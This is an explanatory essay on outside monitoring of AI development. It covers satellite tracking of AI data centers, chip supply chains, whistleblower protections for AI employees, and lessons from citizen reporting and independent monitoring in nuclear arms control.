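# How researchers, journalists and citizens monitor AI development from outside

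## Who watches AI development from outside, and why

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that back them, disclose only part of what they build. Researchers, journalists, commercial analysts and local residents now try to work out the rest from satellite photographs, building permits, trade records, published papers and the accounts of insiders. Much of their work concerns where the large computing sites are, who owns them, how much electricity they can draw and how many chips they hold.

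Monitoring AI development from outside has a precedent in disarmament, where scientists and campaigners proposed that citizens could help check whether states kept their treaties. Societal verification is the general term for citizens, scientists, journalists and other non-state actors checking whether a state or company keeps its commitments. Open-source intelligence is broader and includes any finding drawn from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, free or for a price.

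### Why a frontier model leaves traces

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. To train one, a developer runs thousands of specialized chips together, often for months, while software adjusts the model's internal settings to fit its training data. "Compute" means the capacity of those chips to perform calculations. Analysts often state it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the hardware's performance. The chips sit in an AI data center. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, defines this as one or more neighboring buildings that run specialized AI hardware with a shared owner or operator.

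Such a site is hard to overlook. The largest that Epoch knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its computing equipment alone, without cooling and other overheads, can draw 1,246 megawatts, enough for a city the size of San Diego. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names this equipment as a key reason outsiders can find large sites. Building also takes time. At the sites Epoch had tracked by then, developers took between one and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power, and in that time they cleared land, applied for permits and hired contractors.

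Outsiders can also track the chips, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one firm, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. A count of the world's AI chips can therefore begin at a handful of factories. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses these facts to argue more generally that governments can regulate AI through compute, because outsiders can detect it, regulators can measure it, suppliers can withhold it, and its supply chain is concentrated.

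The traces reveal capacity but not how it is used. The same work cautions that someone who has located a data center still does not know which models run there, and that most data centers also host work unrelated to AI. Measuring electricity use might help, since training draws power in a recognizable rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp report telling training from other work with 97 percent accuracy by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. The signal is harder to pick out at a whole facility's meter, where any load with a similar cycle can set off a false alarm, and researchers working from satellite photographs can take neither measurement.

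### Who wants to know

Some people want the figures so they can judge export controls, the laws under which a government forbids certain sales abroad or requires a license for them. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and nobody can judge whether the policy works without some idea of how much compute China has. A sale of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Outsiders also try to measure the compute China already has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. A related worry is chip diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers or countries that may not lawfully receive them.

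States may also one day agree to cap or pause AI development, and several research groups have proposed how such an agreement could work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments are much more likely to accept rules they can reliably check.

People who live near data centers have more immediate concerns, including the sites' use of electricity and cooling water and their backup generators, which usually burn diesel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites an Electric Power Research Institute forecast that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent now. Residents can use satellite pictures to see whether a company is building what its permits allow.

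These audiences need different things from the evidence. A resident wants to know how many turbines stand at one address, which a single good photograph may show. An official who enforces export controls wants a national total and can accept a margin of error. A party to a treaty would want assurance that the other side has hidden nothing, which is the hardest to provide because it requires ruling out sites that nobody has found.

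### Three ways of finding out

The most direct way to learn what a data center contains is to go in, with the consent of the owner or the host state. There are precedents in arms control, such as New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues imagine inspectors who compare the identifiers on chips with a declared inventory and read logs of what the chips have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet. However, a state with something to hide can refuse inspections.

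Espionage needs no consent. Part of it has even acquired a respectable name, national technical means, which refers to a state's own satellites and other sensors when it uses them to monitor other states' compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe how Washington and Moscow agreed to rely on these systems from their first nuclear treaties onward, and only later added exchanges of data and on-site inspections. The two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's sensors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, borrows that promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. (Wasil and colleagues stretch the term to cover whistleblowers and customs data, on the ground that a state can use them without the other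 side's permission. The older, narrower sense has the advantage of keeping a state's sensors apart from everyone else's.)

No treaty gives the same protection to an agent who recruits an engineer or steals a file. Such spying is also under way. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Public information can offer an alternative to spying only when a state wants to know how much technology a rival has, not when it wants to steal that technology.

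The remaining way is monitoring by non-state actors, which requires neither consent nor the powers of a state and has become cheap. Commercial satellite images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the European Space Agency provides lower-resolution images for free. An outside analyst cannot intercept a message or compel an answer, but can show the evidence. Ifft's arms control essay *Witness for the Prosecution* explains that states find this difficult because their intelligence services fear that a disclosure will reveal sources and methods, so complete sharing with an international body "cannot and should not ever happen." By contrast, a research group that has counted cooling fans in a purchased photograph can publish the photograph, the count and the arithmetic.

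In practice the three overlap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that open-source information and satellite images could identify suspect sites for inspectors to visit.

### The watchers

The research institute Epoch AI publishes an open database of AI data centers. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the institute publishes the data because insiders have proprietary data on the industry and most other people do not.

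SemiAnalysis, a commercial analyst, also uses satellite images, but it sells its data center model to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. Its customers may know a good deal that the public does not. Newsrooms send reporters to the sites. For its report *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*, CBS News interviewed farmers in Inner Mongolia about the data centers there.

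A residents' group has a narrower interest and sometimes a better view. For example, xAI put gas turbines for its Colossus 2 site across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch thought might have been a way to get faster approval. Neighbors would have good reason to count those turbines and check the number against the air permit, whatever they thought about AI in general.

Company insiders can report things that cameras don't record, such as the purpose of a training run or the existence of an undeclared site. Wasil and colleagues count both employees and contractors as potential whistleblowers, and cite a precedent from finance. Three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016 and $83 million in rewards for the three. The US law behind those rewards covers securities violations. An insider who reports on an AI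 project may have no similar legal protection, and faces risks that an analyst of photographs does not.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Arms control specialists distinguish between monitoring, verification and enforcement, while writers on AI often call all three "verification". Ifft defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a judgment, made at the political level, about whether a party is meeting that obligation. Enforcement comes afterwards and consists of incentives to comply and sanctions for failing to.

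A Cold War dispute shows why it is worth distinguishing monitoring from verification. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which was monitoring. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward, and the US government's conclusion that this radar broke the rule was verification. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have made the location legal. Both governments accepted that the radar existed but disagreed about what it was and what the treaty meant. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983 and in a compliance report the next year. Podvig and Woolf recount that the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

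Outside analysts of AI mostly do the first of these jobs. No treaty caps compute, so even an excellent estimate of a data center's size can't be checked against a treaty limit. Outsiders can, however, check whether smaller commitments are kept, such as permits, export licenses and companies' public promises. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of two data centers, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with what their developers had announced, and found inconsistencies. If states did sign an AI treaty, they would presumably still make the formal judgment about compliance. In 2007, a United Nations expert panel on verification welcomed the growing role of the media, academia and non-governmental organizations in raising awareness and supplying expertise, but left ultimate responsibility for assessing compliance with the states that are party to an agreement.

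Ifft adds that an organization with incomplete information may know enough to declare that a state has broken a rule, but should be slow to certify that a state has kept one, because the relevant site may have gone unexamined. The same caution applies to a database that covers roughly half of the world's AI compute.

### From a trace to its use

Someone has to notice a trace of AI development, such as a patch of cleared ground, interpret it, check the interpretation and publish it before someone else can use it to make a policy decision. Epoch's discovery of a group of Amazon data centers illustrates the early steps. Epoch learned of Amazon sites in Mississippi from a report in the *New York Times*. Its researchers knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the area until they saw freshly cleared land with large buildings on it. They then compared the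 buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and the designs matched.

To estimate how much power a site can use, Epoch's researchers count and measure its cooling units, then check the result against permits, company statements or the number of chips where they can. These checks catch mistakes. The first calculation for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was far too much for a building of its size. The researchers later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. If they had published that figure unchecked, an investor or a government office might have used it without looking at the photograph.

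People who publish a finding cannot control who uses it. This raises the central question about monitoring AI development from outside, which is whether it replaces some of the spying that states would otherwise do, and what harm it can do.

Public estimates can replace espionage only if they are accurate, but accurate estimates don't prove that any state has spied less. A government that can look up a rival's data centers in an open database might send fewer agents to find them. It might equally use the database to choose where to spy next, or spend as much as before to verify it.

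Outside monitoring could harm several groups of people. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A public map that marks generators and substations could conceivably help them. Analysts who track researchers by name intrude on the privacy of people who never agreed to be tracked. The people who do the monitoring risk prosecution where secrecy laws are broad, and they can face suspicion elsewhere too. In the United States, some people have linked local resistance to data centers with Chinese influence campaigns. *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction*, published by the Georgetown research center CSET in November 2026, discussed that resistance alongside allegations that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive,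 and cautioned that the episodes were not evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign.

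## Citizen reporting, from disarmament plans to AI employees

The first plans for societal verification relied on informants. In the 1950s, nobody outside government could buy satellite photographs, and the American scientists and lawyers who wanted disarmament worried that foreign inspectors would never find some weapons. Several proposed a treaty requiring citizens, including weapons workers, to report their own government's violations to an international body. Employees of AI companies are now in a similar position, since they too know things that outsiders cannot see.

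### The disarmament plans

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea that civil society could help check nuclear treaties to a 1946 essay on inspection by the physicist Leo Szilard. About ten years later, Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman turned citizen reporting into a method. Bohn described it in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, and Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, called his version "inspection by the people". They worked independently, according to Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971). RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) explains that inspectors using this method look for violations through people who may know about a forbidden weapon, instead of searching the places where it might be.

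In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) came to the idea of citizen reporting after finding gaps in ordinary inspection. Using only public information, his study group asked whether inspectors could catch a country secretly making long-range missiles. Some components looked promising to monitor, such as precision gyroscopes, which require machine tools that few factories can produce. But a cheating country could choose among several fuels and rocket motors, and could build many guidance systems from parts sold in radio shops. The group also found no reliable way to confirm that a country had declared all the weapons it already had.

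Anyone cheating on a disarmament agreement would have to hire people. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas. At about 400,000 hours of work per missile, building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, and a single defector could expose the project.

The argument for citizen reporting weakens as the number of weapons needed to violate a treaty shrinks. Portnoy thought that if a treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep more than a thousand missiles each, neither could add enough to upset the balance without many thousands of citizens knowing. But a few scientists and politicians might put together three or four suitcase-sized warheads after a treaty had abolished nuclear weapons.

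That is a problem for the proposal of Joseph Rotblat, the Manhattan Project physicist who revived the idea in 1992 and named it societal verification, because he wanted it for that second kind of treaty. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, argued that inspection that is 90 to 95 percent effective is enough for other weapons, but that a ban on nuclear weapons requires an error very close to zero, which technology alone could not achieve. He replied to doubters that even a concealed arsenal needs many specialists and complex facilities. This is more plausible for a program that builds new warheads than for one that hides a few old ones.

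### How a report would reach the inspectors

Citizen reporting starts with a duty in the treaty. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, drafted a revised United Nations Charter in their book *World Peace Through World Law*. Under one clause, which Rotblat quotes, any person with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to a UN Inspection Service. Another clause forbade any nation to penalize that person, directly or indirectly.

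A treaty duty to report violations is of little use to someone whose own country treats the disclosure as treason, so governments would also have to change their domestic laws. Bohn's proposal went furthest, requiring every participating state to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to conceal a violation from the international agency. Each state would also have to publicize these laws, and failing to do so would itself be a major violation. Rotblat accepted that such a requirement limits sovereignty, but pointed out that every treaty does, and that Britain had already conceded precedence to European Community law. Portnoy doubted that criminal penalties would achieve much. He expected that people whose government tells them to do the opposite of what a treaty requires will usually do nothing.

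An informant then needs a reporting channel that the government cannot secretly block. Bohn suggested telephone offices that would take anonymous calls. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung wanted to put a free radio transmitter in every household, tuned to the international authority's wavelength. Melman proposed using the mail, which was much cheaper. Inspectors would constantly send test letters to their own office from all over the country, using inks, papers and adhesives that helped reveal tampering. If letters went missing or arrived opened, the inspectors would know someone was interfering. Portnoy also preferred the mail, because it intruded least on the host state.

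Szilard gave the most detailed plan for protecting and paying informants in a satirical story, *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961; online edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019). In the story, a group of learned dolphins convenes a disarmament conference in Vienna in 1987. The Russian scientists propose that an informant could walk into an office of the International Control Commission with his family and make a statement. If the commission judged that the statement revealed a violation, the Russian government would immediately deposit $1 million, which it could recover only by proving the information false. The informant could take his family and the money abroad. If he stayed, he would report his whereabouts every six months, so the commission would know nobody had arrested or shot him, and he would collect an installment each time. Arresting or shooting an informant would be a further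 violation, and anyone who reported it would earn another $1 million. The Americans are enthusiastic, but observe that the award would be almost meaningless in their country unless the Treasury exempted it from income tax.

Szilard's humorous story makes a serious argument for protecting informants. In it, the great powers may leave the treaty at any time without giving a reason, so they stop haggling over the right to inspect each other. Each has to find a way to convince the others that it isn't cheating, or they will leave, so each has a selfish reason to protect informants. Szilard also noticed that as long as states keep some mobile rockets for their defense, an informant might give away the rockets' location, which is a legitimate secret. The conference's solution is to let governments "inspect" informants while they are passing on information, which makes the channel much less useful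 to anyone who is afraid of the government.

Rotblat was less keen on rewards for reporting. He thought people should report out of a sense of moral obligation, and that rewards might encourage them to make things up.

Early advocates mentioned the problem of false reports but didn't try to solve it. Such reports might come from well-meaning people who had misunderstood what they saw, or from a government that wanted to overwhelm inspectors before it cheated. Portnoy proposed screening arms control reports much as the European Commission on Human Rights screened applications. Since 1953, the Commission had received more than 4,600 applications, rejected about 95 percent without asking the accused government for comments, and sent only about 18 cases on to a higher body. Under Portnoy's proposal, the international authority would forward each report to a rival of the accused state. The rival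 would compare it with what its own satellites and spies had found and, he hoped, drop most of the reports. The accused government would have to answer the rest, with documents or an on-site inspection if necessary. If it could neither refute the charge nor correct the violation, it would face sanctions.

Under this arrangement citizen reports could not replace espionage, because a rival would use secret intelligence to decide which reports deserved attention. Portnoy also foresaw that a rival might insist on an inspection that the accused state regarded as a pretext for spying. He therefore wanted states to use citizen reports at first only as a supplement to other methods, and to rely on them more as they gained confidence in the procedure.

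Rotblat's filters were simpler. He would have disregarded anonymous reports, checked whether other informants were acting in good faith, and perhaps penalized deliberate lies. Refusing anonymous reports would reduce hoaxes, but it would also rule out Bohn's telephone calls and exclude the informants who had the most to fear.

### Would anyone know, and would they tell?

Any reporting procedure needs people who know about a violation, are willing to report it and can get word out. Workers might not know about one. Melman himself noted that American factory workers often made parts without knowing what they were for, and that some managements deliberately kept it from them. Portnoy cited an estimate that even the relatively simple V-2 rocket had more than 80,000 parts, and asked how many of the people who made such parts would realize what they were contributing to. Melman proposed that inspectors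 publish a list of warning signs, such as unusual dimensional tolerances or certain kinds of accident. Such a list would be much more useful to an engineer than to a machinist.

Polling from 1958 provides some evidence about whether people would be willing to report. Pollsters working on Melman's study, mostly from George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates, asked people in six countries about the idea.

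| Country | Favored a duty to report secret weapons-making | Would personally report it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 54% | 50% |
| France | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 86% | 73% |
| India | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 80% | 83% |

According to Rotblat, 84 percent of scientists and engineers, the people most likely to know something, were willing to report, compared with 69 percent of other groups. But Portnoy noticed a flaw in the survey. It asked about "someone" in the country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, and it is unclear how many respondents took that to include their own government. People willing to report a criminal gang might not be willing to report the ministry of defense.

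Melman did not expect everyone who said yes to a pollster to act on it, and thought that half of them would be plenty. His method needs only a few informants, so overstated answers weaken it less than one might expect. But these informants must come from inside the secret project, and a government can choose whom it lets in. Melman's own historical examples of secret arms production, in Weimar Germany and in Palestine, involved many people who believed in the cause.

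Rotblat acknowledged that asking people to report their own country goes against habits of loyalty learned in early childhood. Children do not tell on their siblings, he observed, and trade unionists ostracize colleagues who inform. He argued that the stigma would disappear once national and international law required people to report. He also argued that loyalties have always expanded to larger groups as people came to depend on those groups for security, and that nuclear weapons had made it necessary to add a loyalty to mankind. He said scientists, who already thought of themselves as members of a world community, would lead the way.

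Both replies depend on the political climate that Rotblat specified, in which states trust each other enough to abolish nuclear weapons. A state is most likely to cheat after that climate has worsened, when its citizens may well think the cheating is justified. Portnoy expected citizens to be especially reluctant to report a violation that changed circumstances seemed to excuse.

Citizen reporting is harder still in closed societies. Melman concluded that if the Soviet system stayed as it was, inspection there would have to depend almost entirely on the inspectors. Portnoy was more hopeful. He cited an exchange in 1960 in which a scientist asked Nikita Khrushchev whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force, and Khrushchev said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. Khrushchev gave up nothing by agreeing in public, and Portnoy thought the only way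 to learn how governments would respond was to make them an offer.

Rotblat used Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his test case. He argued that once most states had signed a treaty with a duty to report, Iraq would have to choose whether to join. If it refused, other states would assume that it wanted nuclear weapons and would impose sanctions and import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. This account is reasonable for the Iraqi government, but it works less well for an engineer in Baghdad, who would still have to enter a monitoring office that the secret police were presumably watching.

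### The Vanunu case

Rotblat mentions Mordechai Vanunu in passing among people punished for following their conscience. His case shows what an informant risks without protection. Vanunu secretly took photographs while working as a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona. In 1986 he gave them to the *Sunday Times* in London, whose experts concluded that Israel had far more nuclear weapons than outsiders had thought. Before the newspaper published the story, an Israeli agent persuaded him to travel with her to Rome, where other agents seized him and shipped him to Israel. A court tried him behind closed doors, convicted him of treason and espionage, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of those years in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving the country.

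The case supports Melman's theory, since one technician revealed what a state had spent decades concealing, but it raises doubts about the safeguards. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu was not reporting a breach of it and had no international inspectorate to turn to. He went to a newspaper instead. Leaving the country did not protect him, because Israeli agents abducted him from abroad. Asylum would have helped only if his hosts had guarded him, or if Israel had stood to lose something by seizing him. Szilard's rule that arresting an informant is itself a treaty violation was meant to create such a deterrent, but it binds only governments that have signed the treaty.

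### A revival without the informants

Interest in citizen reporting faded later in the 1960s, as the Cold War intensified and reconnaissance satellites gave governments another way to monitor each other. It revived after 2010, and Bansak (2012) describes how arms control specialists had begun to see possibilities in smartphones and social media. One of them, Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, suggested that a state might recruit its own citizens and their phones to help prove that it was not hiding missiles in the woods. She also imagined a network of tablet computers whose motion sensors could detect an illegal nuclear test. A single tablet might shake because somebody bumped the table, but many shaking at nearly the same moment would point to a larger event, and the exact times would help to locate it. Other instruments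 would have to determine whether it was a bomb or an earthquake. She acknowledged technical, legal and political barriers, including the possibility that governments would manipulate the results.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit group in Washington, then spent two years on the subject with officials from the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden. NTI's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) changes the term to mean states or international organizations using information from individuals and expert communities to help verify a treaty. NTI explicitly ruled out relying on citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies".

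NTI had practical reasons for leaving them out. In the United States, a person who passes defense information to someone not entitled to receive it can go to prison for up to ten years. A 2012 Russian law expanded the definition of treason to include helping an international organization act against the country's security, and China's definitions of espionage and state secrets are also broad. A treaty could require its members to change such laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires states to pass laws that bind their own citizens. But NTI expected many potential informants to distrust any promise of protection, and thought that asylum or an international witness protection program would be extremely difficult to run. It also judged that governments would reject any scheme that protected people who disclose classified information.

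These are good reasons, but the redefinition gives up what made the idea distinctive. Bohn and Melman wanted to learn what people knew because instruments could not detect it. A crowd with phones is another set of instruments, and can record a tremor or photograph a truck without learning what anyone intends.

Some researchers still wanted the original version. During the negotiation of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University and a colleague proposed a "Rotblat clause". It would have made societal verification part of the treaty and protected the people who took part in it. The negotiators did not adopt the clause, even though they were drafting the kind of agreement Rotblat had in mind and the nuclear-armed states, which had the most secrets to protect, had stayed away.

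In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, Al-Sayed (2022) criticizes what has replaced Rotblat's idea. She argues that some of today's best-known outside monitoring is easy for states to co-opt, serves American and Western interests, and does little to reduce nuclear danger. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian expanded on this criticism after a 2023 workshop at Princeton. Most of the analysts and money are in the United States and Western Europe, and much of their attention goes to countries that the United States and its allies already regard as a problem. They call this a "selective gaze". A government names a suspect, analysts buy pictures of it, the press reports their findings, and politicians call for an investigation that raises further questions. Advocates of Rotblat's vision, by contrast, want citizens to hold their own government to account. The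 three warn that without this purpose, monitoring may spread distrust between countries.

In AI, the criticism fits an analyst in Washington who studies a data center in Inner Mongolia better than it fits residents who check a nearby site against its permit. Choosing targets selectively does not make the analyst's measurements wrong, but it does mean that a series of findings about one country is poor evidence that others are behaving better.

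### What protects an AI employee who reports

Melman's arithmetic applies only partly to AI. Thousands of people may help to build a large data center, but an electrician who wires it does not need to know what will run there. Only the much smaller number of people who work on the model itself could report that a developer was training a forbidden model or had ignored a dangerous test result. A state could also run an undeclared project inside a known data center, where even the construction workers would have nothing to report. However, a researcher who sees the training logs does not need a published list of warning signs to understand them.

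Three recent measures deal with such employees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's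 general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct and is less help when the conduct is dangerous but legal.

In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened a channel for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it, anonymously if they wish, and the office can reply to them through the same system. A separate law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff against retaliation. The AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the directive would apply to reports of breaches of the act, so for the channel's first eight months the directive did not yet clearly protect the people who could use it.

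The federal measure, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and several colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it was broader than the California law. It would cover contractors and former workers throughout the United States, and it would protect reports about failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger and about security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive those rights.

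The European arrangement has the widest reach abroad of the three. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, so the AI Office can act on a message about a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Its protection for whistleblowers has a narrower reach because it depends on the courts of EU member states, and an employee dismissed in California would in practice need American law. SB 53 and the federal bill direct reports to American authorities or to people inside the company, and neither creates a right to tell a foreign government or an international body. None of the three imposes a duty to report, pays a reward or offers asylum.

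They also don't cover the case that would matter most under an AI treaty, a secret project run by or for a state. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes. An employee in China who reported such a project abroad would risk prosecution under the country's state secrets law, and an American on a classified project would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act. NTI expected any workable protection to exclude classified information, and a government that wanted to hide an AI project from its treaty partners would presumably classify it.

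## What independent analysts found and missed in nuclear monitoring

Few insiders have exposed secret weapons programs, so independent nuclear analysts have mostly relied on seismometers, satellite photographs and public documents. They have done this for about forty years, far longer than anyone has been counting AI data centers, and their record includes one major mistake.

### Seismometers around a Soviet test site

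In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. By late summer American scientists were running instruments at three places around the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million and said the project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

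At the time, the US government was accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The accusation rested on seismic estimates of yield, the energy an explosion releases. Seismologists measure the waves that an explosion sends through the ground, then convert their magnitude to a yield. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the conversion as

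M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants fitted to past explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for differences in the rock beneath each test site. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under Kazakhstan lets more of them through, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger than an American bomb of the same yield. The error can be large. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

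In 1977 a panel advising the Air Force's monitoring center agreed that estimates of the size of Soviet tests needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so as not to underestimate any test. This made legal tests near the limit look like violations. Paine worked for NRDC and was not neutral, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

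Officials also misused the uncertainty. They described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses treated that range as an opportunity to cheat. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or below, and the error could just as easily make a violation look larger.

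Stations inside the Soviet Union could narrow the range, because they can pick up types of wave that are too weak to measure far away. If analysts combine Z independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of K, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of

F = K^(1/√Z)

With K equal to two, two methods give a factor of 1.6 and three give 1.5.

The NRDC stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to measure at first, because Moscow had suspended testing in August 1985. When it decided to resume in February 1987, it ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to The Press' *Soviets to resume N-testing* (1987). The scientists tested the stations with chemical explosions instead. Three US congressmen watched a 10-ton explosion that September, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. In *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground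 nuclear tests*, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) conclude that the experiments proved seismologists could detect and locate underground explosions and determine their yield. They also conclude that this restarted the test ban negotiations. Both work at the institute that was NRDC's Soviet partner, and their assessment of the project's political effect is generous. The project showed that the method worked, but it could not have detected secret tests by a host government that could order the stations switched off.

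Governments took up the idea slowly. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, which NRDC attributed partly to its project, but negotiators dropped the measure before it became law. The next year the White House rejected a proposal for 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. In April 1988 a joint research program with US government funding took over from NRDC. The two countries' later verification protocol for the 1974 treaty named three Soviet stations for American use. *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran 1990) shows that NRDC and the Academy had moved their instruments to two of those places, Arti and Obninsk.

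### Three thousand warheads in the tunnels

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, presented three years of research with his students on the tunnels in which China hides missiles. They had translated documents, studied satellite images and obtained restricted Chinese military papers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The tunnels were real, and the Pentagon had reported on them too. But Karber also suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, while most estimates at the time were in the low hundreds.

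Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, checked Karber's sources. In *Research in the Internet Age*, Kulacki (2011) found that Karber's slide on warhead numbers cited a handful of Chinese blog posts, whose writers were only asking whether a rumor was true. The rumor came from a 1995 article in *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine known for political gossip. Kulacki went to Hong Kong to find the article, and then found its probable source, a 1986 piece by an American naval officer in a small British journal. *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (2011) compares the two. The officer had divided China's arsenal into 44 percent bombs, 34 percent strategic missiles, 20 percent tactical missiles and 2 percent mines, while the magazine's figures were 40, 34, 25 and 1 percent.

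So an American's guess was repeated in Hong Kong, on an internet discussion board and in a student essay, and came to be known in the United States as a leaked Chinese military document. Karber defended the slide by saying that Chinese sources widely repeated the number, but they were all repeating the same article, so the repetition added no evidence. Kulacki (2011) found in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* that the new reference in Karber's revised slide also led back to *The Trend*.

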